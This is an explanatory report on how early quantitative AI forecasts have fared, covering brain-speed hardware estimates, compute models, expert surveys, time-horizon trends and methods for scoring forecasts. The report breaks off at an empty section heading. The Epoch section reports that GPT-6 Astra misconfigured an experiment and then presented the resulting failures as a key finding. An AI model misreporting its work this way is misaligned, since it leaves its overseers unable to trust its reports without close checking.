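# How early quantitative forecasts of AI have held up

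## The forecasts and what has happened since

AI forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on what machines will be able to do, especially on when they will match people. In 1973 Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists about when that would happen. Nearly all of them thought it would take more than twenty years, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of the field for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Since Michie's poll, forecasters have compared brains with computer chips, multiplied long chains of probabilities, fitted curves to test scores and written fictional histories of the next few years. By December 2026 enough has happened to check many of the inputs to these forecasts, although most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

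### How the forecasts work

The oldest quantitative method compares the speed of computers with that of the human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a brain carries out per second, then extended the trend in computing to the year when a machine would match it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used versions of the same method. It assumes that computing speed is the limiting factor, but most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

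Later forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train a capable machine, which is different from the speed at which it runs. To train a modern AI system, its developer runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The system's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, and each operation is one FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

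Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers also find ways to get the same result with less. The fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance goes by the name of algorithmic progress. Forecasters fold the two together:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a base year

Suppose that some years after GPT-3, a developer can match its performance with a tenth of the original compute and uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model. By 2020 standards, the new model has 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. That is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3, two from spending and hardware and one from better methods.

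Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used this quantity to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect is comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used biology (a brain, a lifetime of learning, the whole of evolution) to estimate the compute required, then looked for the year in which effective compute would reach that level. An error in the requirement moves the date further when effective compute grows more slowly. A thousandfold error moves it by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by nine years if it grows tenfold every three years.

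Takeoff models add a feedback loop, in which AI does part of the research that produces better AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of human tasks to AI that can do 100%. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts much later. It measures from an Automated Coder, AI that can take over all the coding at a leading AI project and replace everyone who did it, to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's takeoff has to pass the Automated Coder on its way to 100% of tasks, so most of a two-year takeoff by his definition could be over before takeoff by the AI Futures definition had begun.

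Some forecasters have avoided relying on one mechanism. Users of The Uncertain Future, a web tool that the Singularity Institute launched in 2009, entered their own probabilities for many separate questions, such as how fast hardware would improve and whether a catastrophe would interrupt research. The tool combined their answers into a curve. Expert surveys leave the choice of mechanism to the respondents. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, for example, surveyed the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, among other groups, and published the results in 2014.

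Trend extrapolation starts from measured performance, and since 2025 the most influential measure has been the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which falls as the human time rises. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one half. In symbols, with t the human time, h the horizon and β the steepness of the fall, the chance of success is

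P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h this gives one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than h, and is a quarter of h when β = 1. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. At its horizon, an agent succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than succeeding on a random half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

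Finally, some forecasts are written scenarios that describe events year by year. The AI Futures Project published the best known of these, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 and built its own models to support the scenario's dates.

The table lists one example of each kind with its target. The dates for Moravec, Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and the survey median comes from Muehlhauser. The January 2026 row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

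| Kind of forecast | Example | Target | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-speed hardware estimate | Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machine | 2010; Moravec changed it to 2040 in 1999 |
| Multi-part probability model | The Uncertain Future, 2009 | Human-level AI | None: every user gets a different curve |
| Expert survey | Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 50% chance by 2050 |
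| Training-compute model | Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2050 |
| Takeoff model | Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all tasks | 2040 |
| Written scenario | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI that outperforms the best human coders | 2027 |
| Trend extrapolation | Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 |

### Why the dates do not line up

The seven forecasts in the last column cover more than one event, and even forecasts that share a label can have different targets. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Muehlhauser reports that they meant a system able to handle "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers used the same term for something much harder: unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In this report, HLMI has the later, harder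 meaning unless otherwise noted.

Any machine that meets the 2023 survey's definition also meets the 2014 survey's, but not the reverse. The median forecast was 2050 in the 2014 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Because the later group gave an earlier date for a harder milestone, the real shift in expert opinion must be larger than three years, by however many years one expects to pass between the two milestones. The two surveys also polled different people. The 2023 respondents gave a median of 2116 for the automation of every occupation, even though that sounds like nearly the same milestone as the one they dated to 2047.

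Muehlhauser showed how many choices such a definition leaves unstated. It could require the machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. It could instead require 70% of occupations, a year of training and human cost. A system that did every job at a thousand times the wage would pass the 95% test and fail the 70% one. A cheap system that could do 80% of jobs would pass the 70% test and fail the 95% one, so the date when one test is passed puts no bound on the date for the other.

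"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is an even looser term. Most people who use it mean AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but there is no agreed test. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought AGI had arrived. Many forecasters who use stricter definitions still think it is years away, even though they could agree with Brockman about everything the model can do.

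### The record from 2012 to 2026

The modern record begins in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Investment then grew, and by 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

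OpenAI released GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, in 2020. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chat interface to a later model, and AI became a mass product within weeks. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems.

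Time horizons give a rough common scale for these years. GPT-3's was about nine seconds, GPT-4's about four minutes, and GPT-5's, in August 2025, a little over two hours. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. It estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra, who now works at METR, reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so wide that the central figure is nearly useless. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled person, on the new tasks with checkable answers.

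Few of the older forecasts had predicted the results of autumn 2026 so early. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

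### What the models still fail at

That same month, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks that its own staff do regularly and graded the results by hand, as it would an employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the grading criteria on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a hired contractor.

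*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains why a score of 65% still means a failed task. The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had handed it in. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A junior researcher might make the first mistake, but the second is more worrying because someone has to read the work closely to catch it. The group had also dropped one chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step.

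Epoch's sample is small and comes from one employer, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

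*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a large gap between how AI performs on tests and at work. It converts benchmark scores for the leading models into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes from tasks inside the company. The factor is probably too big, partly because the 26.7 hours were converted from scores rather than measured. METR's measured figure two months later was about the same length, but at the much easier 50% standard. A large gap would remain after any reasonable correction, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

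In 2016, Muehlhauser expected this kind of unevenness. By the time a machine reached human level at the last occupation on a list, he thought, it would be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A forecast for "every task" is fulfilled only when AI reaches the target in its slowest-developing ability, so a major success in mathematics does little to bring that date closer.

### Which dates have passed

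Moravec's original 2010 is the only headline date in the table that has passed, and it was wrong, since AlexNet was still two years away. The median respondent among Müller and Bostrom's top hundred gave a 10% chance of HLMI, as the survey defined it, by 2024. HLMI did not arrive by then on any ordinary reading of "most human professions", which is the outcome to expect 90% of the time if the probability was right.

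Cotra's median forecast for the end of this month was a 24-hour horizon, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. In March she thought that forecast already looked much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her median, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the match is less exact than it looks.

*AI 2027* comes due next year, though in December 2025 its revised model put the full automation of coding at about 2032. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts are for the late 2020s, and OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Moravec's second date and Davidson's, both 2040, remain open, as do the two medians of 2050.

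## How to score a forecast whose date has not come

Nobody can mark a forecast for 2050 right or wrong in 2026, but most people who made one also gave something that can be checked sooner, such as a probability for a nearer date or a figure for the price of computing. Evaluators can test the probabilities with scoring rules and calibration curves, and can test the reasoning behind the date by checking a model's inputs, rerunning it with better ones and measuring the pace of events.

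### Scoring the probabilities

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score. For a single question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event had not happened, it would have been 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

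Because the score squares the error, a forecaster who believes the probability is p but states f should expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = p, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The logarithmic score is also proper. A forecaster who gave an event probability f scores −ln f if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had nearly ruled out. A forecast of 1% then gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million gets 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends the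 logarithmic rule when the mistake to avoid is missing a catastrophe.

Both rules need an outcome, so they cannot score a forecast whose date has not come. Most of the AI questions that have resolved were short-range, and someone who predicted next year's test scores well may not predict 2050 well.

We can also score forecasts on the fact that AGI has not arrived yet, but this is weak evidence. Suppose one model's probability of AGI by the end of 2026 was 2% and another's was 40%, and AGI, on some agreed test, does not arrive by then. The models' probabilities for that outcome were 98% and 60%, so the evidence favours the first model by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the first by 62% to 38%. If AGI had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the second model by 0.40/0.02, or 20 to 1.

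The Brier scores in this example are 0.0004 and 0.16, a 400-fold difference that makes the second model look far worse than the evidence warrants. The logarithmic scores differ by 0.49, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 1.6. Non-arrival is even weaker evidence against the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's top hundred, who gave a 10% chance by 2024. It would favor a rival forecast of 1% by only 1.1 to 1.

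To draw a calibration curve, one groups many forecasts by their stated probability and plots the share of each group that came true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance will happen. Calibration is one part of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Events given the same probability form a group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. It is high when a forecaster can tell the events that will happen from those that will not.

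A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no skill. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, gives the example of someone who predicts heads with 50% confidence before each toss of a fair coin. Tetlock and colleagues found a real case when they compared forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons. Experts and non-experts had almost the same calibration error, 0.002 and 0.003, but the experts had twice the resolution.

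Calibration curves also need many questions. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each, anywhere from one to five of them could happen without casting much doubt on the forecaster. Few long-range AI forecasts have both a stated probability and a date that has passed, so a curve drawn from them would be mostly noise.

### Testing a model piece by piece

Models also contain figures that anyone can look up later, such as the price of computing in a given year. Once that year has passed, a reader can compare each assumed value with the real one. Growth rates deserve the most attention because errors in them compound. If a model assumed that computing power would grow by 50% a year and it grew by 40%, the forecast is 7% too high after one year and double the true figure after ten.

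The inputs we can check may not be the ones that matter most. In a training-compute model, the date depends heavily on how much compute transformative AI requires, and we cannot learn that from price data. A model with accurate inputs can also have the wrong structure.

Another test is to rerun the original model with the real figures and everything else unchanged. If the forecast date moves a long way, bad data had a large effect on the old forecast. If it barely moves, any remaining disagreement is about the model's structure or the inputs that nobody can check yet.

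Rerunning the model with corrected inputs produces a new forecast, though, and nobody can score it yet. Whoever reruns the model also chooses which inputs to correct, and may be tempted to adjust the structure until the model reproduces the past. A model that fits the past well can still forecast badly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for the falling cost of technologies. One of them, from the economist William Nordhaus, fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from the comparison.

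For a scenario that describes events year by year, one can instead measure how fast events are following it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the procedure as writing down a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest to match. The pace multiplier is the observed speed divided by the predicted speed. For example, if a quantity doubles every 4 months in the scenario but every 6 months in reality, the multiplier is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the scenario had 24 months left, those months would now take 24 × 6/4 = 36 months.

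That last step assumes that the rest of the scenario will slip at the same rate as the beginning. It might not, especially if later events depend on AI speeding up AI research or on spending that cannot keep growing. The multiplier also depends on how one averages the predictions. The AI Futures Project's overall figure for *AI 2027* was about 65%, but a simple mean of the individual predictions, nearly half of which were about compute, gave 75%.

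### What to compare the score with

An easy set of questions will give almost anyone a good score. As Muehlhauser noted, a forecaster can be right all the time by predicting things like a world population above 5 billion in ten years. A score therefore needs a baseline, meaning the score of some method that takes no insight. The simplest is "no change", and a more demanding one is "the trend continues". Forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score:

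skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Zero means no better than the baseline, and 1 is perfect.

Tetlock and colleagues' study is one of the few with a long horizon, stated probabilities and baselines. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022. The table shows the average Brier scores. The "base rate" column gives the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen but not where.

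| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

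At 25 years the nuclear experts had a skill of 58% against "no change". That is much better than Tetlock's earlier remark that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" would suggest. Muehlhauser quotes the remark in Open Philanthropy's footnoted edition of the review. But only 15 nuclear experts took part, and their result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests the good results came from a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

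For AI, a forecast of "no change" is too easy a baseline, because the best systems have improved so steadily since 2012 that anyone who predicts improvement will beat it. A forecaster who claims to understand what drives progress ought to beat an extrapolation of the trend.

### How a good score can mislead

Ten correct forecasts about ten AI benchmarks may be little better evidence of a forecaster's skill than one, because a single strong model can raise all ten scores at once. Counting them separately makes the forecaster's record look much stronger than it is.

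Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to score. Muehlhauser's review includes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. It is much clearer what would fulfill a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000.

When a forecast is loosely worded, the grader decides the result, and the grader is often the forecaster. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. They counted 33 of 69 predictions as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. They publish the reason for every verdict, so outsiders can object. But they also chose the questions, and neither percentage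 means much without a baseline.

Muehlhauser found that people argue over whether long-range forecasting works by listing a few examples that suit their view, either prescient forecasts or famous failures. It is better to grade a complete list written in advance, because selected examples from the same list could support either view. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) reports that fewer than half came true on time. In computers and communication, however, about 80% did, which Albright attributes to trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

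Even a correct date can come from bad reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the state has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other puts survival at 90% and a bomb, if the state survives, at 20%. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.67, though one had misjudged the regime and the other the weapons programme. An AGI forecaster could likewise get the year right by setting the compute requirement far too low and expecting hardware to improve far too slowly, because the two errors would offset each other.

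### Forecasts over ten years or more

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises to learn how accurate long-range forecasts had been, and concluded that very little could be learned from them. Most had no stated probabilities or usable baseline, and many were too vague to judge. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), to check at least 400 old forecasts, but then warned readers against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

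Studies of technology forecasts have produced somewhat firmer results. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate, as were those with shorter horizons. They also concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

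In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti graded 1990s forecasts about the weapons of 2020 and found them quite accurate. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies* (2025), puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

The best evidence comes from prices, because researchers can test a method on thousands of past cases. They pretend to be in, say, 1985, fit a formula to the data up to then, forecast the following years and compare. The two leading formulas are generalised versions of Moore's law and Wright's law:

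Moore: cost = A × e^(−gt)

Wright: cost = B × Q^(−w)

Here t is time, Q is the total number of units ever produced, and the other letters are constants. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, also called the learning curve or experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles.

Nagy and colleagues ran this test on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's. The two were close because production usually grew exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals. Their agreement is therefore weak support for a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

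Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. After τ years, the error of a forecast is

error = τ × (true rate − estimated rate) + sum of the shocks

If the forecaster estimated the rate of progress from m years of changes, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows roughly as τ + τ²/m. With five years of data, this is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large at twenty years. In Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies, errors grew roughly in line with this formula. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

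This is good support for extrapolating the price of computing a decade ahead, with error bars that widen every year. It is much weaker support for a date for AGI, which also depends on how much computing AGI needs. The test also favored trends, because Farmer and Lafond had left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Among the technologies they kept, the costs that fell fastest also fell least steadily, which makes it harder to extrapolate something as fast as AI.

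Forecasts based on trends can also underestimate progress. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* tested old forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The ranges from Moore's and Wright's laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. This was probably because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would make the misses closer to one mistake than to several.

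## Computers as fast as a brain

The brain-speed method needs three numbers: how many operations a brain performs per second (R), how many a computer at a fixed price performs today (S), and how many years that figure takes to double (d). The computer catches up with the brain in

year = this year + d × log₂(R/S)

Suppose $1,000 buys 10^12 operations per second and the brain performs 10^16. If speed per dollar doubles every year, a $1,000 computer will match the brain in 13 years. If it doubles every two years, it will take 27 years. These estimates cover only hardware, so a forecast of AI also needs a guess about when someone will write the software.

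### The estimates and their dates

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Hans Moravec (1998) started with the retina, which finds edges and motion in an image, because computer-vision programs already did something similar. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

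That figure had grown a hundredfold in about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls putting the brain at 10^12 in the early 1970s and at 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by neuron count instead of volume. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he settled on 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

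These are all hardware dates. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec did not expect machines to start rivalling human intelligence until 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives his AGI dates as 2010, then 2040, but neither date appears in Moravec's own history. The 2010 forecast, which apparently failed, may be a hardware date that someone misread as an AGI date.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations a second for each. He expected a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 in 2019 money) to reach that speed in 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the requirement to 10^16 for a computer that does what each brain region does, and put it at 10^19 for one that simulates every neuron in detail. He predicted brain-equivalent supercomputers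 by 2010, brain-equivalent personal computers by 2020, good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

Shane Legg relied less on an estimate of the brain's speed. In a blog post of December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he projected that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. For the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

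### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. His 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, has a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The forecast gives 1.1 × 10^15 for 2020 and passes 10^16, the figure for one human brain, in 2023. Graphics cards are the cheapest way to buy that much computing power. A card's peak speed is its number of cores times its clock rate times two, because each core can do a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which launched in January 2025 at $999, has 10,752 cores running at about 2.6 billion cycles per second, so its peak speed is about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

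The table compares three Nvidia cards, at their list prices, with what Kurzweil predicted for the year each one launched. All the speeds are for 32-bit numbers, the usual format for graphics.

| Year | Card | FLOP per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's figure for $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RTX 2080 Super ($699) | 1.6 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^15 (1999 book) | 210 times |
| 2020 | RTX 3080 ($699) | 4.3 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 (2005 formula) | 27 times |
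| 2025 | RTX 5080 ($999) | 5.6 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 (2005 formula) | 890 times |

A graphics card is only part of a computer, and buyers often paid more than the list price, so the actual shortfalls were larger. Adjusting for inflation would shrink them, but only by a factor of about 1.6 between 2005 and 2025. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) puts the 2019 miss at about a thousandfold, but it compares against an Apple desktop costing over $10,000, which is an expensive way to buy FLOP.

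The number format matters more than any of this. Kurzweil wrote of "calculations" without specifying their precision, and neural networks can use much less precise numbers than graphics can. With 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, the RTX 5080 peaks at 9 × 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia advertises twice that because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. One 4-bit operation may be a fair equivalent of one signal crossing one connection in the brain. Even by this measure, the card reaches only 1/11 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and 1/56 of what his formula gives for 2025.

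The formula failed because it assumes that the growth rate keeps rising. It predicted that speed per dollar would rise 44-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the 32-bit figure for these cards rose by about a third. The RTX 3080 was unusually good value, and Nvidia's engineers have since put much of their effort into low-precision arithmetic, but no choice of cards would close a gap that size. Legg doubted in 2009 that the growth rate would keep rising much longer.

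Kurzweil also gave more than one date. He told Forbes, in a piece The Kurzweil Library republished as *Long Live AI* (2005), that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020, three years before his formula reaches that level. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, gives the early 2030s as the date for 10^17, which the formula reaches in 2026. To meet even this later date, $1,000 would have to buy about 1,800 times the RTX 5080's 32-bit speed within a decade.

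Moravec's forecasts held up much better. In 2009, Legg mentioned that a PC with two high-end graphics cards already ran at around 10^13 FLOP per second. Such a PC cost far less than $10,000, so Moravec's hardware forecast from the 1980s came true at least ten years early, if graphics card arithmetic counts as equivalent to his general-purpose instructions. His later target of 10^14 for $1,000 by 2030 is less than a factor of two away in 32-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 5080 already exceeds it in 16-bit arithmetic.

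The forecasts for supercomputers were close as well. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP per second in 2011, within two years of Kurzweil's date. The American machine Frontier reached Legg's 10^18 in 2022. The record at the end of 2020 was 4.4 × 10^17, so his forecast from eleven years earlier was too high by a factor of about two. Legg also expected 10^20 before 2030. On the 64-bit test that ranks supercomputers, the best machine in 2025 was more than fifty times slower than that. But by late 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a combined peak of about 10^20 in 16-bit numbers.

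### What a fast computer lacks

Training a capable program takes far more computation than running it, so a computer as fast as a brain can run one long before it can train one. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. Moravec's 10^14 machine could in principle produce nearly 300 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken the same machine about 95 years and Kurzweil's 10^16 machine about one year.

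OpenAI trained GPT-3 on thousands of chips at once, before a $1,000 computer was as fast as a brain. A forecast based only on the price of computing would have missed the growth in companies' spending on it, which is one reason later forecasters estimated training compute instead.

In a published exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to drive progress in AI (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He pointed out that if it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since gone some way towards giving a few researchers supercomputers.

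In the exchange, Moravec also argued that most human intuition is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take fast computers and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which the speed estimates leave out. He was right that the knowledge was needed, and roughly right about the quantity. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to about half a terabyte. But Moravec expected robots to build up this knowledge in stages, in parallel with the evolution of the brain, rather than companies to collect it from the internet.

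The forecasters only partly foresaw where the learning algorithms would come from. Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's methods from ever better scans. Legg thought neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AGI for at least five years, and bet that machine-learning researchers would find a substitute for the cortex within ten. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, which he had read that graphics cards could train about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors. Three years later AlexNet, a different kind of deep network trained on two graphics cards, started the modern boom. Legg's list did not include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation.

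Legg's bet on learning also led him to expect, at the end of 2011, an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned versions of each ability, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. It could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

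### Kurzweil's wider record

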